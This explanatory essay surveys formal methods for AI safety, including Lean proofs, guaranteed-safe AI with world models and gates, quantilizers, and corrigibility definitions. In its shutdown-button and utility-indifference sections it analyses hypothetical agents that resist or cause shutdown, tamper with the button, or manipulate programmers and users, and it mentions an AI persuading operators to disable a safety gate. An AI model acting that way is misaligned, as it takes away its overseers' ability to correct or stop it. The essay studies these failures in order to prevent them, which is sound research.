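*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory as a way to predict how models generalize, by relating their training data to the structures that form inside them. Researchers could then choose data that leads to the structures they want, which Resolution calls patterning. The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning with a large amount of data, but developers train networks by gradient descent, so a Lean proof of the formula would not show that real training behaves the same way. Researchers also cannot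 use the theory to tell an honest solution from a deceptive one. It might help developers decide when to intervene in training, but Resolution expects them to need something else, such as debate, to decide what behaviour to aim for.

### The formalization

Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution produced the Lean proof. One researcher worked with agents on a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps and stayed close to the published literature. The researcher then put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge. It started other agents to work out the mathematics in ordinary notation, write the Lean code and check that the project stayed on course. Apart from the plan and some instructions saved from earlier projects, the agents needed little support.

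The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote about 300 million. About 90% of the tokens they read were text the system had already processed and could reuse cheaply. Resolution estimates the total cost at $135,000, or about 23 cents per line.

This is good evidence that agents can formalize a long proof cheaply, but much weaker evidence about alignment research. Hironaka's theorem was 62 years old, with settled definitions and a published proof, so nobody had to work out what to prove or whether it was true. Companies have formalized known mathematics on a larger scale. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, announced 16 million lines of code covering a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Resolution's founders had expected their own automation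 to begin differently, with people and agents working back and forth and gradually building something large.

A Lean proof can also settle an open question before people understand the proof. Hironaka's theorem does not cover positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some fixed number of times gives 0. Outside Hironaka's case, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Resolution of singularities* gives an answer to a closely related question only for shapes of up to three dimensions. On 6 December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár released an anonymous Lean proof for positive characteristic and for mixed characteristic, another case that Hironaka left open (*Resolutions*, 2026). Its 4.5 million lines took several days to compile. Bhatt and Kollár had only skimmed the explanations that a language model wrote from the code, and did not guarantee that these matched it.

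Mathematicians already know what resolving a singularity means, so they can find out what the anonymous code proves by reading only its final statements and the definitions behind them. An alignment theorem would probably rest on new definitions. For example, a successful check of a theorem about honest AI systems would show little about their honesty until people agreed that the theorem defined honesty correctly.

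The formalization does give Resolution's agents a library to build on. A shortage of such libraries stopped the student who wanted a bank of alignment questions. Resolution reports that it has used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory and can now automate more of the theory, such as work on sampling. Working fast is risky because mistakes in a library can spread to everything built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

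### The case against automated alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research. Two of its four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution. The paper sets aside the possibility that AI agents deliberately sabotage the research. It considers a scenario in which agents and people work together to estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess the one after it. The paper warns that an estimate could look convincing and still be badly wrong.

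Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong, because agents trained on that judgment will learn its errors. Other sciences have recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. In alignment, however, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

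Errors in AI-written research may also be harder to spot than errors in human work. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments. Formal checking addresses all of these concerns for proofs, but they still apply to the definitions and statements if agents write those too.

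The paper's remaining reason is that agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated. Lean would catch a deductive mistake that every agent made, but not a false assumption that they all shared. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personas. If each paper had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 5%. Ten Lean proofs that assumed the same theory would carry the same risk. A program could do this calculation, but somebody would have to know about the shared theory and estimate the chance that it is false.

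A checker also cannot determine how much a measurement shows about alignment. Nobody can safely put a superintelligent system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how well the results apply to the real case. A theorem about a toy model is another substitute, so under Resolution's plan, researchers would make some of this judgment about the assumptions of theorems instead of about experiments. That may be an improvement, because a formal theorem's assumptions are written out and people can examine them one by one.

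Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for judgments like these, and both have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before it designs new ones, but if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training may not help. Developers could also split a hard judgment into easier ones, as debate does. Some of the parts would still require judgment, and existing protocols have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

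One of the paper's proposals for further research is a scored task in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new results. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. Reviewers could then check a handful of results carefully and would have fewer correlations to untangle. But the score would measure only agreement with the original research, so an accurate summary of mistaken work would also score well.

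## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Resolution hopes to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour unlikely. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI start from the finished system, however its developers trained it, and try to prove that its effects on the world will stay within set limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that set out to put the idea into practice.

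Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a very capable system. If a driverless car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they got used to such cars. About a quarter of American bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

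### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification. It produces a proof that the system does, an upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing time. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification.

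Without a world model, people can prove things only about a system's outputs. A company could prove that its DNA synthesizer never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogen sequences, because that only requires comparing strings of letters. To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, the company would also need a model of what DNA does in a human body.

For a driverless car, the specification could be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would describe the roads, the weather, the car's own parts and the behaviour of other road users. The verifier would have to show that the car keeps to the rules in every scenario the model allows. During a journey, monitors would check that conditions still matched the model, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not.

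Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
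| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Test templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
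| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a bound on how much remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

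A high level is not necessarily realistic, and nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. But only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only have to trust a small checker such as Lean's kernel.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the tank below 80 degrees" rather than "make as much money as possible." Once a system has met such a specification, it has no reason to keep optimizing.

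### A small certificate

A controller keeps some quantity x near zero, such as the difference between a tank's temperature and its target. In the world model, the next value of x is

x′ = 0.9x + w

where w is an outside disturbance that never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. At the start, x is between −1 and 1. The specification is that x must always stay between −2 and 2.

No number of simulations could cover every possible sequence of disturbances. A certificate can, and here it is simply the set of values from −1 to 1. A checker has to confirm three facts about this set:

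- Every possible starting value is in it.
- Every value in it satisfies the specification.
- No single step leads out of it, because |x′| ≤ 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.

It follows that x never leaves the set, however long the controller runs. The third fact looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem stays_inside (x w : ℝ) (hx : |x| ≤ 1) (hw : |w| ≤ 1/10) :
    |9/10 * x + w| ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 := abs_le.mp hx
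  have h2 := abs_le.mp hw
  exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith [h1.1, h2.1], by linarith [h1.2, h2.2]⟩
```

The assumption hw is the part of the world model that limits the disturbance, and Lean takes it for granted.

Suppose someone has left a valve open and the disturbance is really 0.3 at every step. If x starts at 1, its next values are about 1.20, 1.38, 1.54, 1.69, 1.82, 1.94 and 2.04, so it passes the limit at step 7. The error was in the world model, since the proof was valid and the checker checked it correctly.

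A monitor that computed the disturbance, x′ − 0.9x, at each step could have caught this early. At the first step, the disturbance was 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, three times the assumed maximum. A backup system would then have had several steps to act.

The designers could also have made the weaker assumption that disturbances can reach 0.2. The set from −2 to 2 would then be a valid certificate, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. If disturbances could exceed 0.2, no certificate would exist, because a steady disturbance could eventually push x past the limit.

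This world model gives a range of disturbances without saying how likely each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to cover all of them. A wider range is more likely to include what the person does, but fewer useful systems will pass verification.

Some certificates bound a risk instead of ruling it out. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. Similarly, if a quantity that depends on a system's state is never negative, never increases on average from one step to the next, starts at 0.001 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is at most 0.001. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. ARIA's *Funded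 projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that works on such certificates.

### From a gatekeeper to secure software

Dalrymple, in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, set out the beliefs behind the British programme. He expected AI systems to find and exploit situations beyond human experience, which would make testing unreliable. One of his examples was a strong amateur who beat superhuman Go programs, which failed to detect when a ring of their own stones was about to be captured. He also believed people would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human well-being depends on. He conceded that verifying a fully general AI system might be impossible, but thought such a system could help write specifications for ambitious tasks and then find solutions that people could certify.

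ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", which it described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop a language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates. A second part, with £18 million for a single non-profit organization, would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results to problems such as managing energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

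ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He would probably have chosen no team, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

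Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had become the programme's director by May 2026, when she explained the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis. She moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and verification. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes, are to follow, and the candidates include power grids, transport and medical devices.

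The first change fits developments in mathematics, where general AI systems became good at writing proofs sooner than many people had planned for. The second is a retreat from the programme's original ambition for alignment. A gatekeeper was supposed to control what a powerful AI system could do, while secure software only makes some of that system's possible targets harder to attack. But a power company can install a verified firewall without waiting for governments or AI developers to agree.

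Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start because people designed the environment. A processor's instructions and a network's protocols have written definitions, so much of the world model exists before verification begins. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a manned helicopter. But the work needed for the proofs rose steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

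Proving that a program is harmless to everything else is much harder. Proving that a firewall never forwards an unauthorized message mostly requires a model of the firewall. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, its developers would need a model of every database it might contact, including its bugs.

According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, teams can now apply at any time for funding to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They must state their assumptions and the kind of attacker they have in mind. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. The attacks complement the proofs because attackers can look for false assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.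 ARIA has yet to announce the teams from its first cybersecurity call. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Writing and auditing the assumptions

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust in the results will depend increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. In the tank example, a checker can verify the three facts, but somebody has to decide whether the limit of 2, the equation and the figure of 0.1 are right. A model of a power grid could involve many thousands of such choices, and AI agents may have made most of them.

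One part of the programme therefore covers how people and AI systems work together on formal documents. Some tools would help them translate between a rough intention, a diagram and a formal statement. Others would help the people affected by a system work out what they need from it, including things they know from experience but have never written down. (Whose preferences a specification should reflect is a separate question.) For auditing, an AI system would look for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. It might ask the tank's engineers whether the disturbance could ever be 0.3, and show them how the tank would then break the limit at step 7.

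Ammann also wants people to be able to follow a project that moves far faster than they can read. Tools would point them to the decisions that most need their attention and record where each choice came from. While the finished system runs, monitors would compare observations with the world model, as in the check on the disturbance. If all this works, a small group of people could supervise a much larger group of AI agents. This is still a goal, and an AI assistant that misses the same hidden assumption as the AI author would give people false confidence.

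The software company HASH leads this work, as Vilkinsons (2026) describes in *Safeguarded AI*. He adds that ARIA once considered fine-tuning leading models a precondition for using the programme's mathematical tools, but no longer does.

The programme's underlying tools are meant for AI agents as well as people. ARIA's researchers are looking for a common mathematical language in which engineers could combine, say, a differential equation for a turbine with the program that controls the turbine. They also plan a database that accepts certain changes only with a proof, so that every theorem in it is true as long as the proof checker and the axioms are sound.

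The database would store certificates next to the models they belong to. These could include neural certificates, in which a trained neural network serves the same purpose as the set from −1 to 1 did for the tank. A common type is based on Lyapunov functions, quantities that shrink as a system settles. For the tank, |x| works outside the set. If |x| is above 1, its next value is at most 0.9|x| + 0.1, which is smaller, so a tank that starts at 1.5 drifts back toward the set. For a complicated system, nobody can write such a function by hand, but an AI system can train a network to approximate one. The checker then confirms the inequality without relying on how the training went.

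### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Engineers have very little experience of proving what a physical system will do. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to look for design errors in the rover's landing computer. The tool could examine every permitted input, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. Makers of driverless cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

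The difficulty is greatest for some of the threats that worry people most. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI bioengineer that would verify, for any given DNA or RNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology such a proposal needs to a thousand years of progress, and notes that biologists do not know what much of our RNA does. In 2022, simulating about 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simplified bacterial cell was a leading achievement. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and an infection can last for years.

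Even a perfect theory of biology would need data about the bodies it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Such data are hard to collect. In 2024, researchers published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes.

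Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The reply is correct, but somebody has to estimate ε, and for a system that interacts with people or living cells, an accurate estimate may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

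They also argue that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. That would take accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems too quick, because a hostile system needs to be right about only one workable plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything that could go wrong. The necessary knowledge might also exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can audit. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, which is one reason they suggest giving the verifier a range of behaviours instead.

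Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. If the tank's owners had relied on a year of successful tests, they would also have assumed that no valve would be left open, but probably without writing it down. With a formal model, an engineer can dispute the figure of 0.1 and a monitor can check it.

Ordinary engineering offers some support for the approach. Engineers build bridges that last for centuries without a complete model of the river valley, by following design rules based on physics and long experience. An AI system could prove that its bridge follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof. But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system that wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and collapses anyway. To protect people from a hostile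 designer, the rules would have to exclude every such design, which is much more than they have to do now.

A valid proof may also describe a different system from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer cannot easily tell whether its circuits match the design in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system running it. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that certificates would let parties who do not trust one another verify each other's AI systems, much as countries verify compliance with nuclear treaties, though nuclear inspectors visit the sites. Ammann lists matching the proof to the system as an open problem and suggests starting with cryptographic methods and secure hardware.

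Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall because developers could reuse the same specifications and methods for each new system. That is plausible for firewalls, which all do similar jobs, but less so for general assistants, whose developers don't have a satisfactory specification to reuse.

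### The limits that theorems set

Other critics argue from undecidability that verified safety is impossible in principle. A question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure finishes with the right answer for every program.

Suppose a procedure A could decide, for any program, whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. Someone could then write a program D that runs A on D's own code. If A returns "safe", D does the harmful thing, and if A returns "harmful", D stops. A is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

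Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three.

Program D shows how such a conflict arises. Let A now be an AI system that may decline to answer. If A called D safe, D would do harm and A's claim would be false. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that A will never call D safe, and so that D will never do harm. People can state this conclusion, but A cannot state it without making it false. A is therefore worse than people at answering one question, so it is not an AGI under this definition.

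The conclusion depends mostly on the definition of AGI, under which a single failure on a contrived program disqualifies a system. A verifier behaves well if it is never wrong, even if it sometimes declines to answer.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys more results of this kind. One, by Agarwal, is that no algorithm can always decide whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property if the system's architecture can run any program. For ordinary feed-forward networks, the question is decidable but NP-hard, so every known method takes impractically long in the worst case. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10^90 possible input combinations, and there may be no general shortcut to checking them all.

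Another result in the survey, by Yao, is that checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete for some kinds of AI policy. As with the Alignment Research Center's circuits, if every safe policy of these kinds had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, so some safe policies probably have no certificate of practical length.

Systems that keep changing cause a further problem for any checker with a fixed budget. If the checker tries a million inputs on each new version, every version could pass and still be unsafe, because each could misbehave on an input that the checker did not try.

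All these results concern a verifier that must handle any program it is given. Developers can instead design a system so that its certificate is easy to find, require a new certificate for every new version, and refuse to deploy anything without one. This policy will exclude some safe systems, but no unsafe system will pass if the world model is right.

The tank can illustrate this. Suppose that a huge neural network which nobody understands now controls the temperature. It chooses a command u at each step, and the new world model is

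x′ = x + u + w

where w is again at most 0.1 in either direction and x again starts between −1 and 1. A small program, the gate, stands between the network and the heater. It passes on a command only if x + u is between −0.9 and 0.9. If the command fails this test, or if the network does not answer in time, the gate uses u = −0.1x instead. That makes x + u equal to 0.9x, which is also between −0.9 and 0.9. In every case, therefore,

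|x′| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

and the set from −1 to 1 is still a valid certificate.

This proof makes no assumption about how u was chosen, so it covers every possible neural network, including a malicious one, even if predicting the network is undecidable. However, the gate also blocks some harmless commands. For example, with x = 0.5 and u = 0.45, x′ could be at most 1.05, well below the limit of 2, but the gate would still reject the command.

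Großmann accepts that the worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but he denies that anyone can give a general guarantee for systems in open-ended use. For those systems, the world model matters more than the theorems. The tank's gate works because, in the model, the network can affect only the temperature. If the network could also send messages to the tank's operators, it might persuade them to switch the gate off, and the proof would not cover that. To control the messages too, the designers would need a test for harmful persuasion as definite as the test on x + u, and nobody has one.

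## Mild optimization and corrigibility as formal definitions

The gate on the tank sits outside the system and blocks some of its commands. Other researchers have tried to define safe ways for the system itself to choose what to do. One is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Another is corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown. The best-known form of mild optimization has a short definition and a guarantee with a two-line proof. Researchers have formalized corrigibility in several ways since 2015, but each version allows behaviour that most people would call incorrigible.

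### Quantilizers

An AI system whose only goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash, regardless of the damage. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer design. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as a list of possible actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions in the base distribution.

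Suppose each action a also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. Write D(a) for the probability of a under the base and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer either discards a, so that Q(a) = 0, or keeps it and scales its probability up to D(a)/q. An action on the boundary gets something in between. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

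∑ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × ∑ D(a) c(a)

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base.

If one of 1,000 equally likely actions causes a catastrophe, choosing from the base carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 100 highest-scoring actions. If the catastrophic action is among them, the risk rises to 1 in 100, which equals the bound; otherwise it is zero. A maximizer would be certain to take the catastrophic action if it had the highest score.

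*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee when the hidden effects are never beneficial. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base does, all the hidden harm might come from that action. Many AI systems add a bonus for human-like behaviour to their score and then take the highest-scoring action. If the base makes 1,000 actions equally likely, such a system could raise the risk 1,000-fold.

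The guarantee is short in Lean, including its proof:

```
theorem quantilizer_cost {n : ℕ} (D Q c : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hc : ∀ i, 0 ≤ c i) (hQ : ∀ i, Q i ≤ D i / q) :
    ∑ i, Q i * c i ≤ (∑ i, D i * c i) / q := by
  rw [Finset.sum_div]
  apply Finset.sum_le_sum
  intro i _
  calc Q i * c i ≤ D i / q * c i :=
        mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ i) (hc i)
    _ = D i * c i / q := by ring
```

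The theorem is false without the assumption hc, which rules out hidden benefits. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions has a hidden cost of 100 and another has a hidden benefit of 100, so that the base's average cost is zero. If the quantilizer keeps the harmful action and discards the helpful one, its average cost is 1, which exceeds the theorem's bound of ten times zero. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

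The other assumption, hQ, is the fact about quantilizers proved above. A fuller version would define a quantilizer and derive hQ from the definition, which would have to cover tied actions. Carey's printed definition does not specify which of several tied actions marks the cut-off. If all 1,000 actions tie and the first one marks the cut-off, that action gets a probability of −8.99. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoids the problem by sharing the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to the base.

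These repairs are small, but the theorem does not address the hard question of which base distribution is safe, because it holds for every D. If one action in 20 from the base is catastrophic, the bound at q = 0.1 allows a risk of one in two. The base must also contain useful actions. If people would find a cure for some cancer only once in a million attempts, the designers need a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the base's risk.

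Repeated decisions make the choice harder. Suppose a catastrophe takes five unusual steps in a row, and the base takes each with probability 1/100, for a total risk of one in 10 billion. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could take each with probability 1/10. Its total risk would then be one in 100,000, or 100,000 times the base's risk.

A quantilizer can also meet the definition while doing something plainly wrong, such as building a maximizer and handing it the task. MIRI answers that a good base distribution would make this action very unlikely, so the problem is again how to choose the base distribution.

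Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning system leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary systems at the intended goals of all three tasks. But they did clearly better than plain imitation of human players only at hopping, and somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three that the theorem covered.

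These systems learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games. In a comment on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a writer who had proposed a related design called training a real quantilizer an open problem.

### The shutdown button

Corrigibility is much harder to define. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and keeps itself and anything it builds correctable. They found this description too broad to formalize, so they studied a narrow case, an agent with a shutdown button.

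The programmers have a utility function U_N for the agent's normal task, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions, the source of the informal list in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down on command.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
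3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they also obey.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent and the chance of a press is one half. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent expects 6 on average, so it would give up 1 to block the button and get 9 for certain. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 and would do better to press the button itself. If it could not reach the button, it might alarm the programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent has an incentive to prevent a press whenever the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one whenever the reward is too high.

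### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard watching an AI system with a finger on a detonator. A clever system would simply try to take control of the guard or the detonator, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent gets a correction f on top of U_S if someone presses the button. For a first action a,

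f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

In the example where shutting down is worth 2, f is 8, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Blocking the button would lower that by 1, to 9, so the agent no longer has a reason to block it.

This design meets the first condition because f does not depend on what the agent does after someone presses the button, so f cannot give the agent an incentive to avoid shutting down. The design also meets the fifth condition, at least in theory. The agent pursues U_N as if nobody would ever press the button.

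The fourth condition fails completely. Suppose the agent writes control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would sacrifice 0.01 of the task's value. The agent leaves this feature out even if U_S deducts 1,000 for machines that keep running after the shutdown button is pressed, because f rises by 1,000 and cancels the deduction.

The second and third conditions fail in a less obvious way. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent's score for each option is its average utility on the assumption that nobody presses the button:

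watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

build the arm: 1 × 10 = 10

With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. In a more serious case, the agent might have a reason to change programmers who tend to press the button when things go well for the agent.

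Soares and colleagues had also proved that the agent will never sacrifice any task value to make a button press more or less likely. But the theorem measures task value on the assumption that nobody presses the button, and by that measure the arm is an improvement. The theorem is therefore not a formal version of the second and third conditions, though a researcher could easily mistake it for one.

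*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses Taylor's repair, causal indifference. The agent reasons as if something outside its control had set the button, so the button's state is no evidence about the coin. Both options are then worth 5. The agent also prepares for shutdown, so it has a reason to make the machinery obey. It still has no reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to press the button.

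### Definitions that include the person

Carey and Everitt therefore included the person's decision in their own definition. Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep a user talking. It may influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it may open a new window after the user has asked. They call the chatbot's behaviour shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the system and anything it has built shut down.
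- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average, given what they know.
- Caution: shutting the system down would leave the person with an average utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

Caution stops a system from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off.

Together these conditions guarantee that the person's average utility is not negative. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average is therefore at least what the person would get by always shutting the system down, which the caution condition requires to be zero or more.

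Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them if they changed their minds, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt also used the definition to settle this conjecture. They proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to not obstructing a person who changes their mind, as long as the change does not make the person less vigilant.

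A system can be shutdown instructable and still manipulate people. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. The cure outweighs the manipulation, so a vigilant user has no reason to request shutdown, and all three conditions for shutdown instructability hold.

An automated researcher could not easily use this definition either, because vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function. If developers could write that function, they could build a system that maximized it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as debate between AI advisers to help people stay vigilant. Their theorem requires that the person be vigilant with certainty, so somebody would still have to show that an approximation was good enough.

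### Thornley's theorems

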